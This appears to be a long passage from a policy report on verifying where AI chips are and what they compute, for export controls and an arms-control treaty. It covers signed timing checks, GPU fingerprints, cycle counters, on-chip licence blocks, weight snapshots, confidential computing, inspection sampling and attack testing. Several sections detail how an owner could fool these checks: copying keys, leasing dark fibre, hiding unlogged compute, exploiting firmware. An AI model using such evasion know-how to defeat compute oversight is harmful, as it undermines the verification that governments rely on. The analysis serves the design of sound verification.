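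The stricter assumption, that signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka, with a measured one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit grows to 1,400 km and reaches the Chinese coast, so the verifier can no longer rule out China even though the chip never left Japan. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip.

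The design document instead calibrates its distance estimates by having landmarks time signals to one another and fitting a curve that covers about 95% of the distances observed for each delay. This gives much finer estimates, with a median error under 100 km in research the document cites. But the curve describes ordinary traffic, so an owner with an unusually fast private line can make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. Calibrated estimates can give an export officer a lead, but only the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum is secure against a rival state.

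### What a cheater can fake

Suppose an owner moves a chip from Singapore to Beijing and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in its place. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it must forward every challenge to Beijing and wait for the signature to come back. This adds delay, which can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. But if the owner has copied the key from the chip to the Singapore computer, that computer can sign at once. The method actually locates the key, so it locates the chip only while the key exists nowhere else.

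Added delay can still mislead a verifier who uses response times to estimate a chip's position. IAPS cites experiments in which Gill and colleagues slowed a computer's replies and shifted its apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A time limit prevents this because the verifier treats a chip's location as unproven unless the chip answers fast enough to show that it is in a permitted area, whatever the reason for the delay.

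Even with a time limit, it is difficult to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, which changes the round-trip time by less than a millisecond. An owner could shorten the delay further by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no public traffic. IAPS estimates that a line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding a large cluster.

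Attackers can also target the landmarks. According to IAPS, Jiang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can shift a device's estimated position by about 700 km. This threat is much more serious for a treaty than for export controls. An American official who wants to show that a chip is outside China can put landmarks in friendly countries. But a treaty verifier who wants to confirm that a chip is still in Chengdu would need landmarks nearby, on territory that the inspected party controls. Those landmarks would need secure enclosures and inspections of their own.

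### CSET's assessment and the cost

The fullest comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, listed five kinds of method in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, pings (timed replies) and clues from surrounding networks. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria, and all the other methods fell short on security.

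CSET then compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET therefore recommends using pings as the routine check and sending inspectors to investigate the resulting leads.

CSET also proposes centralising the system. AI chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance for somebody to lose track of them or pretend to. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, however often it changes hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, would certify an independent operator to run the servers. Rival states could not adopt this part unchanged, since China has no reason to trust an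 operator certified by an American agency. They would need an operator acceptable to both sides, or two separate sets of landmarks.

CSET expects such a system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but stresses that the method has significant shortcomings, which other work has given too little attention. Voltgrid News, in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), relays two of them. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia would not trigger an alarm.

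CSET calls the cost of its system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but that leaves out the staff who investigate alerts, the inspectors, and the records of where each chip should be, all of which CSET's system requires. IAPS based its estimate on the cost of the landmarks, assuming several dozen at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

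Finer accuracy also takes more landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. At IAPS's rates, 500 landmarks would cost roughly $4 million to $11 million over three years. The higher figure is about the price of 300 AI chips in a smuggling deal that AI Frontiers describes, so the landmark servers are unlikely to be the main expense.

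### Tests on real chips

Delay-based verification has moved beyond simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (May 2026) mentions demonstrations on Nvidia H100s. The H100 already has the key and the signing circuits, and AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only need to update the firmware for the chip to communicate with landmarks.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports more detailed measurements of rented GPUs, made with an ordinary customer's access. For an Nvidia B200, it used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. One probe recorded a reply that was impossibly fast for its distant registered location, which the paper attributes to an error in that location. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.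 For an older V100, which had no reliable probe as close, the result was only accurate to within 270 km.

The fastest reply from the B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 km of the nearest probe if the signal travelled at fibre speed, or within about 118 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A treaty verifier would have to use the larger figure. Alpay and Alpay also note that a host can refuse to run the test.

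### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Since a copied key defeats the timing check, some researchers want to identify each chip by physical features that nobody can copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes such a method. Happel works at TamperSec, the enclosure developer. The method resembles the physically unclonable functions used in some enclosures, but it runs as software on unmodified GPUs.

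A GPU contains many small processing units that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes these units race to read and increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing differences. It also depends on a seed, a number that determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait before starting.

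Before a chip is sold, its maker would run the program with many secret seeds and store the results. Later, the verifier would send one unused seed, time the reply and compare the result with the stored one. Using each seed only once prevents anyone from replaying an earlier reply.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to match the remaining two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

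A treaty would have to tell millions of chips apart, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to check whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

The program's running time is another obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, nearly a hundred times as long as a signal's fastest possible round trip between Singapore and Beijing. If an owner made the program 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would offset almost all of that travel time. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and say that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten. Until someone shows that it is, the fingerprint is better evidence of which chip replied than of where the chip was.

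Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. The map stayed stable through six hours of heavy use, and they argue that it defeats relays because a substitute chip would have a different map. But an owner who controls the machine might record the map and send a copy from somewhere else, which Tee and Happel's changing seeds are meant to prevent.

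### Objections and replies

Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location tracking is not feasible at scale, that it would give hackers a new target, and that users could route pings through proxy networks. The proxy argument works against systems that look up a chip's internet address, but a proxy can't shorten the time a signed reply takes. Hoefer's stronger argument is that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping would be the same in both cases.

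Hoefer also expects honest companies to bear most of the burden while sophisticated smugglers carry on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a similar complaint about the burden in an industry letter. IAPS concedes that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get round the system. It argues that they would have to spend money to do so and would sometimes make mistakes, while less capable smugglers would give up or get caught. This is a reasonable defence for export controls, given an estimate cited by Tavenner that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It is less reassuring for a treaty, where a false all-clear could lead the other side to relax its guard.

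Buyers in particular are concerned about privacy. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that many would rightly feel uncomfortable with this level of surveillance, and that restricting access to American AI encourages China to invest in its own. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a ping doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or anything about the customer's work. The coarse accuracy that protects a company's privacy also limits what the verifier learns. Even so, a government may not want a rival to know the location of a military data centre to within 20 miles.

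Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive alternative, in which systems sold together check regularly that they are still near each other. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. The verifier would learn that the machines were together, but not where they were.

Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips can't respond to a landmark. The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips. It says periodic on-site audits can cover offline sites. But Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out beforehand, so visits have to be random or at very short notice. Remote video is cheaper, but Avellar warns in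 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that owners could stage it or generate it with AI. Under a treaty, the offline sites would probably include the most secret ones, where surprise inspections would be hardest to negotiate.

### What a treaty would gain, and why it needs a register

Location proof lets a treaty's verifier check declared chips between inspections. Suppose a state declares 50,000 chips at one site. If all of them answer quickly enough, and nobody has copied their keys, the verifier knows they are still in the area. If 2,000 stop answering, the verifier knows which ones to ask about. If the owner instead moved those 2,000 chips to a building a few kilometres away and they kept answering, the check would not reveal the move.

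A delay-based check provides no evidence about chips that have never responded to one. Such a chip might be in a warehouse, broken, or training a forbidden model. Avellar notes that these checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage, before anyone switches them on. They also would not cover chips that a state had made domestically and never declared.

Silence becomes informative only if the verifier already knows that the chip exists. The treaty therefore needs a register that records every chip's identity as it leaves the factory, along with its owner and intended location, and that the parties update whenever the chip is sold, moved or scrapped. The verifier can then work out how many chips are missing:

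unaccounted chips = chips made − chips that answer − chips that inspectors have confirmed to be offline, in storage or destroyed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how useful such records can be. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia. The discrepancy was found only because there was an import figure to compare with. Without a general register, researchers have to estimate total smuggling from known cases, which gives very uncertain results. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, enough for about 3 to 16 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

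CNAS (2025) proposed a partial register, under which companies would notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. A treaty register would also have to cover chips that stay in the country where they were made. Both sides would have to register chips at the factory, because an owner who plans to hide a chip will not report it later. Each side would also need a way to check the other's production figures, since a factory that under-reports its output could supply unrecorded chips.

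### Milestones reached and not reached

Avellar suggests that export controls could test mechanisms for later AI agreements. Because of these controls, location checks are already further along than most other treaty hardware, but the remaining milestones mostly concern problems that treaty verifiers can't tolerate, even though export officials can.

| Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
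| An AI chip already on sale answers a timed, signed challenge | Reached, with demonstrations on the H100 |
| Public measurements place a working AI chip to within 100 km | Reached at fibre speed for one B200 with a probe nearby |
| A location tool runs on a large number of chips | Reached: Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Physical fingerprints replace stored keys | Partly reached: they identified 24 chips, but nobody has shown that they work at scale or with precise timing |
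| Outside specialists who hold a chip fail to fake its location | No public test |
| Rival states agree on landmarks inside each other's territory | Not reached |
| A register follows both sides' chips from the factory onward | Not reached |

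## Recording what chips are used for

A register and a location check can show that 50,000 chips are still near their declared site, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To check a limit on training, a verifier also needs a usage record, which is a log of the chip's work kept by the chip itself or by a device attached to it.

### What the record has to contain

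A limit on training would probably be a maximum number of operations, meaning the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Counting them on each chip separately is not enough, because developers spread a large run over many chips. A run of 10^26 operations on 29,000 chips needs only about 3.5 × 10^21 from each, which is far below any plausible limit. The record therefore also needs to show when each chip performed its operations and which other chips it exchanged data with, so that the verifier can add up the pieces of a run.

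The record should also contain hashes of the model's weights or training data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, like the firmware fingerprint in an attestation. The verifier can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if the owner later shows inspectors a different file, the hashes won't match.

The record must be authentic, meaning that nobody has altered it, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. Authenticity is easier to check. The chip can sign each entry and include in it the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. But this protects only the entries that the chip made. If an owner can switch logging off while running a job, the record will omit that job and every signature will still be valid.

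A record of chip use can be incomplete in two ways, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a MIRI fellowship post that gives the author's own views. The verifier may not know that some chips exist, or some of the work done on known chips may be hidden. A chip register addresses the first problem, but the second is the main difficulty for a usage record.

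### How much a gap can hide

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

If a tenth of such a cluster's work goes unlogged, its owner can hide a run of 10^25 operations. The owner could create that gap by keeping 2,900 chips out of the record, or by turning off logging on every chip for 2.4 hours a day.

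Recent disclosures make a hidden run of that size look more serious. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead.

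On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing power. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more. Nesov thinks that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, newer methods might reproduce it with about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, and the danger also depends on which abilities a treaty is meant to prevent. Still, a verifier could hardly dismiss a hidden run of 10^25 operations when a leading developer wants regulation to start there.

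The share of unlogged work that matters also depends on how many chips the owner has. The table shows what fraction of a year's computing an owner would have to hide to complete a run of each size, again at 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Chips owned | To hide 10^26 operations | To hide 10^25 | To hide 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 7.9% | 0.79% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 0.79% | 0.079% |
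| 1,000,000 | 0.79% | 0.079% | 0.0079% |

A million chips is close to the number that Epoch AI attributes to China. The last column matters because a treaty drafted by MIRI has a strict threshold of 10^24, as Gloria Z notes.

Honest operators will also leave gaps, because chips fail, restart and lose their connections. If these gaps came to 1% of the working time of a million chips, they would cover more than 10^26 operations a year. The verifier can't treat every gap as cheating, but scattered gaps are hard to use for training because the chips in a large run usually have to work in step. Gaps that occur at the same time on chips with fast links between them are more suspicious, which is another reason to record times and links.

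The count must also include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude Sonnet models performed almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. During reinforcement learning, the model generates huge numbers of trial answers. This looks much like serving customers, so a chip owner could try to log it as ordinary use.

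### Counting clock cycles

The cheapest record would use counters that AI chips already contain. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes firmware that reads the chip's count of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its circuits. A regulator issues a signed licence for a set number of cycles. The chip subtracts cycles from this allowance as it runs and halts when none are left, unless its memory holds another valid licence.

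A cycle count shows how long a chip has been running. Multiplying it by the maximum number of operations the chip can perform per cycle gives an upper limit on the chip's work. For a chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed, this limit is 2.5 times the work actually done. The limit also doesn't distinguish training from other work, so an owner could declare that a chip was serving a few customers and use the spare capacity to train a model.

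The chipmaker, or anyone who stole its signing key, could sign firmware that falsifies the count. An owner with the chip in a laboratory might get it to accept altered firmware or might interfere with the clock. Petrie suggests comparing the chip's several clocks to detect such interference. The mechanism needs no new circuits, so most of the cost is in writing the firmware and distributing licences. But Petrie and Aarne warn that outside auditors would struggle to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip works as intended.

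Many processors also have performance counters, which track particular kinds of activity such as calculations or memory reads. A verifier could compare these counts with the work the owner declared. More detailed counts make false declarations harder, but Gloria Z points out that they may also reveal what the owner wants to protect: in an attack called CounterSEVeillance, researchers used performance counters to recover secrets from a protected program.

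### Thousands of small meters

A single meter gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. Every block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its circuit will not work.
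2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. An old licence fails because the number is different.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its circuit.

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block and needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

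An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks to unlock the chip, without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie notes that the finest features of current AI chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Ansari sees a weakness in this arrangement, because the blocks are exposed across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Making them resist a state that attacks them openly is a more ambitious goal.

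The blocks record only the remaining allowance, which they lose when the power goes off. The lasting record is the authoriser's list of licences, which shows the most work each chip could have done but contains nothing about links, data or models. Petrie mentions a signed audit log in the blocks as future work. A block currently holds no secret worth stealing, because it checks licences with a public key. Signing log entries would require a secret key, which would remove that advantage.

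The holder of the authorising key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would require several parties to sign together. A chip designer could also leave a route through the chip that no block controls, or a factory could alter the blocks. The blocks take up space on the chip, and adding them requires cooperation from chipmakers and years of waiting for a new generation of chips. Each round of licensing sends out about 10 kilobytes, which the operator of an isolated data centre may see as a possible leak. A faulty block could also stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use.

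### A processor that sees the traffic

The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG design could keep a much fuller record, because all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through it. In principle, it could work out the operations from the program, take the time from its own clock, list the devices it has exchanged keys with, and hash incoming data. Petrie and Aarne's detailed example is counting operations across many chips. They also require the processor to keep accurate time and store its data confidentially.

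Ansari contrasts this concentration in one processor with Petrie's scattered blocks. Anyone who opens the enclosure unnoticed and alters that processor can falsify everything it records. The parties who approve its software could do the same if enough of them colluded. The record will also have gaps if some traffic takes a path that the processor can't monitor.

Building the processor into the AI chip would mean waiting years for a new design. A separate processor could plug into a spare slot in an existing server and read the chip's memory, though a supplier might divert some chips before anyone installed it. Petrie and Aarne also found that Nvidia's confidential computing, an existing security feature that hides a customer's work from the machine's operator, blocked other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. Nvidia might have to change that feature before an outside monitor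 could work alongside it.

### Snapshots of the model

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes a different approach and records pieces of the model itself. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and training changes them at every step. Weights saved partway through are therefore a trace of the run that produced them. The scheme has four steps:

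1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip. If the owner knew the times, he could swap in harmless weights just before.
2. The chip copies its share of the weights to ordinary storage, which the owner keeps.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It either stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before the chip resumes.
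4. Inspectors later read the hash and ask the owner to account for the weights that match it.

Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. If the chips work in step, the whole run may have to wait whenever one freezes for a snapshot. A run on 29,000 chips would involve about 2,900 snapshots a day, or one every 30 seconds. If each snapshot took a second and held up all the other chips, the run would lose about 3% of its time.

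The owner could spoil the record in several ways. He could run older firmware that has no logging, and install the new version shortly before an inspection. Shavit would prevent this by making chips refuse old versions and report their updates remotely. The owner could also keep the weights in an unexpected part of the memory, since every program arranges memory differently. If the chipmaker colludes with him, it can sign firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off. Shavit acknowledges that such collusion matters especially when the inspected party is a powerful state.

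The scheme's exemptions leave another gap. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. Until someone finds one, some chips must run without the logging firmware, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor. Exempting even 1% of a large fleet could hide a training run of 10^25 operations.

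Working out which model a run produced is a further, harder step. A hash of a model's weights doesn't show how many operations went into them or what data the developer used. Shavit proposes that owners keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and prove that this transcript leads to the recorded snapshot. Repeating the whole run to check would take as much computing as the original, small hardware differences would probably change the result, and owners won't hand over their data. Shavit lists finding a more private check that needs less computing as an open problem.

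### How many chips to inspect

Shavit doesn't expect firmware to resist tampering by an owner with unlimited access to the chip, so he adds physical inspections. Inspectors choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the register, read the stored hashes and look for damage. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

The chance of finding at least one offender follows the same rule as random checks for corrupted devices, with *f* now the fraction of chips that broke the rule and *n* the number inspected:

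1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of chips broke the rule, inspecting about 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming inspectors recognise every violating chip they inspect. The required sample size is about the same for 20,000 chips as for 2 million.

With snapshots, some offenders will have nothing incriminating in their logs. Shavit's formula allows for this. Slightly simplified, the number of inspections needed is:

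*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f* × (1 − e^(−*rm*)))

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *r* the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and *m* the number of days each chip spent on the forbidden run. At one snapshot every ten days, 95% of chips that worked on the run for a month will have at least one, and the number of inspections rises only from 230 to 242. If the chips worked on it for just ten days, 63% will have one, and the number of inspections rises to 364. But the cheater gains little from such a short run, because finishing the same work sooner takes more chips.

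A training run of a given size is harder to find in a larger fleet of chips. The 2,900 chips that could complete 10^25 operations in 100 days make up a tenth of a fleet of 29,000, and 22 inspections would probably find one of them. In a fleet of a million chips they make up 0.29%, and inspectors would need almost 800 inspections. A government could also spread a run across several companies, each contributing only a few chips. Shavit proposes treating the companies as one owner, which would require more inspections.

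Even so, inspecting enough chips to catch large training runs is manageable. Shavit estimated that 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. But to catch a run as small as GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of an owner's chips every year.

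### Recording work inside a protected environment

An agreed measuring program inside a trusted execution environment could also keep a usage record. Gloria Z describes how this could grow out of existing products. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have built AI services on confidential virtual machines, isolated software computers whose memory the operator of the physical machine can't read. Before a customer's app sends data, it requests an attestation and checks that the machine started with the published software.

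A treaty verifier could make the same check. The agreed software would run the model, record the computing resources it uses, and regularly add a summary to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An entry might show that a server used a certain model on certain inputs at a certain time, identifying the model and inputs only by their hashes.

If the isolation holds and the software is sound, such a record is authentic, but it covers only one virtual machine. The owner can start a second one on the same hardware without the logging software, and the first cannot detect it. Every attestation the verifier sees would be true, and together they might seem to account for every chip. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting to one virtual machine and monitoring a whole chip the gaping hole in the plan. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, an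 owner who hid 1% of the capacity could use it to perform 10^24 operations in less than four months.

Gloria Z suggests several cross-checks. The verifier could compare the declared work with the site's power use and network traffic, or rerun a random sample of jobs. It could also request a quick calculation that uses the declared weights. A chip that had moved those weights out of its fast memory to make room for another model would return the result too late. Each check leaves some room for cheating, but a cheater would have to keep a false account consistent across all of them.

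### How many chips one environment can cover

Nvidia's confidential computing can now protect work spread over many linked chips, which it must do to be usable for large models. Its coverage has grown in steps, so texts from 2024 that describe it as unable to do this are out of date.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 | None inside the environment |
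| H100 and H200 servers, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8, with 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell generation, first mode | 1 | None inside the environment |
| B200 servers with the 590 driver | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode, released with its 570 series drivers, put eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine but left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted to improve performance. The next generation of chips, Blackwell, has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, and Nvidia says workloads run at nearly the same speed with the protection on.

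The software took longer to arrive. Nvidia's release notes for the 580 drivers describe a Blackwell mode with one GPU per virtual machine. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get NVLink working in a protected machine with eight GPUs, but later confirmed that such systems ran with the 590 driver.

Nvidia says that its third generation of confidential computing, on Vera Rubin, covers the full rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes the company calling it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". A run on 29,000 chips would still fill about 400 racks, so the verifier would have to combine about 400 separate reports and check the connections between racks some other way.

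This progress helps a usage record in one way, by providing evidence of which chips the owner has linked. In the Protected PCIe mode, attestations cover the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. But Nvidia built the system to protect a customer from whoever operates the machine. Under a treaty, the customer and the operator may be the same government. Stronger encryption would then also hide that government's work from the verifier, unless the agreed logging software was running inside the encrypted environment.

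### Conditions for relying on these environments

Gloria Z sets out what a verifier would have to establish before relying on such an environment:

- The hardware reports its state correctly, even when its owner can attack it physically, and the verifier rejects reports from versions with known flaws.
- The measurement taken at launch covers everything that affects the software's behaviour, and nobody can change that behaviour afterwards.
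- The software follows the agreed policy, and auditors can confirm that the running program came from the source code they reviewed.
- Outsiders can audit the hardware and establish who made its keys and who might have copies.
- The records account for all the computing resources at the site.

Gloria Z thinks the condition about launch measurements is perhaps the most likely to fail. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it stressed that settings outside the measurement could change what the software did. An owner could exploit such a setting without breaking any encryption, and the attestation would still look valid.

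Gloria Z thinks engineers can work through most software flaws, and even the many known attacks on the hardware. Open chip designs and reproducible software need money and cooperation as well as engineering. There is no settled design for proving that records are complete, and the biggest open question is how rivals could trust keys from a few chipmakers.

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of this work, since customers also want proof that a service is private. That is plausible for the isolation and the software audits, but less so for completeness, because customers have little reason to care what else a data centre is doing if their own data is safe. The parties to a treaty would probably have to pay for that part themselves.

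### Milestones reached and not reached

By December 2026, the parts of an authentic record were in commercial use. AI chips count their own cycles and attest to their firmware, companies run AI services on software that customers can check remotely, and eight linked B200 GPUs can share one protected environment. Nvidia has announced the same capability for a rack of 72 GPUs. Researchers have also tested protocols for verifying AI work in protected environments, though with small models on ordinary processors.

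Progress on completeness is much further behind. Petrie's blocks and Shavit's snapshots remain designs, and nobody appears to have publicly reached any of these milestones:

- A current AI chip keeps a signed record of all its work, including work in virtual machines that the owner did not declare.
- Snapshot firmware runs throughout a training run on thousands of chips, and its operators publish how much it slowed them down.
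- One record combines reports from hundreds of racks and correctly identifies which chips worked on the same run.
- Operators measure how much chip time goes unlogged for innocent reasons. To expose a hidden run of 10^25 operations a year among a million chips, the unexplained part would have to stay below about 0.08%.
- An independent team with full control of a monitored cluster tries to hide 1% of its computing, and the verifier finds it.

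## Testing the hardware by attacking it

Location checks and usage records are only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs them. Neither a working demonstration nor wide use shows that this hardware can withstand an attack. Cloud companies were already relying on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments when university researchers broke them in 2025 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

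Surviving an independent attack is therefore the most informative milestone toward treaty-grade hardware. A successful attack shows that the tested version of the device is not secure enough for a treaty. A failed attack is weaker evidence that it is, and how much weaker depends on who the attackers were, what resources they had, and how long they tried.

### Conditions to fix before the test

Organisers should publish the conditions before the test begins. Otherwise a maker who dislikes the result can argue afterwards that the attack was unrealistic, and a maker who likes it can leave out how little the testers were allowed to do. For treaty hardware, the conditions should cover at least:

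- Access: the testers keep the device in their own laboratory and may open or destroy it, as its owner could.
- Time: the organisers state both the working hours and the calendar time, since some attacks need long periods of measurement.
- Budget: the sum includes rented equipment and the salaries of specialists.
- Sample devices: the testers get enough to ruin several while they learn.
- Knowledge of the design: the testers receive the full plans, because a state may obtain them by spying.

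The organisers also have to define a successful attack. Opening a tamper-evident enclosure doesn't defeat it if inspectors can see the damage. A fair test would mix devices the attackers have opened with untouched ones and ask inspectors to tell them apart. This would also measure how often inspectors accuse an innocent owner.

The cost of breaking thousands of devices matters more than the cost of breaking one. If a state spends *F* to develop an attack and *c* to carry it out on each chip, opening *n* chips costs *F* + *nc*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *F* is $20 million and *c* is $5,000. Opening the 2,900 chips needed for a hidden training run of 10^25 operations would then cost $34.5 million, which many states could afford. If *c* were $500,000, the total would be almost $1.5 billion. A test report that gives only the cost of the first break omits the cost per chip, which is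 the figure a treaty most depends on.

### How certification grades an attack

Common Criteria is an international framework for certifying security products. Its general method doesn't separate the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it, but European guidance on applying the method does. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains how to score attacks on devices in protective housings. Evaluators assign points for each of six factors, once for devising the attack and once for a different attacker who repeats it from written instructions. The table applies ENISA's points to a hypothetical attack.

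| Factor | What the attack requires | Points to devise | Points to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to devise, up to a month to repeat | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Secret documents to devise, none to repeat | 3 | 0 |
| Sample devices | One fully working device each time | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| Opportunity | No risk of detection while devising, a week or more of risky access to repeat | 0 | 5 |
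| Total | | 17 | 20 |

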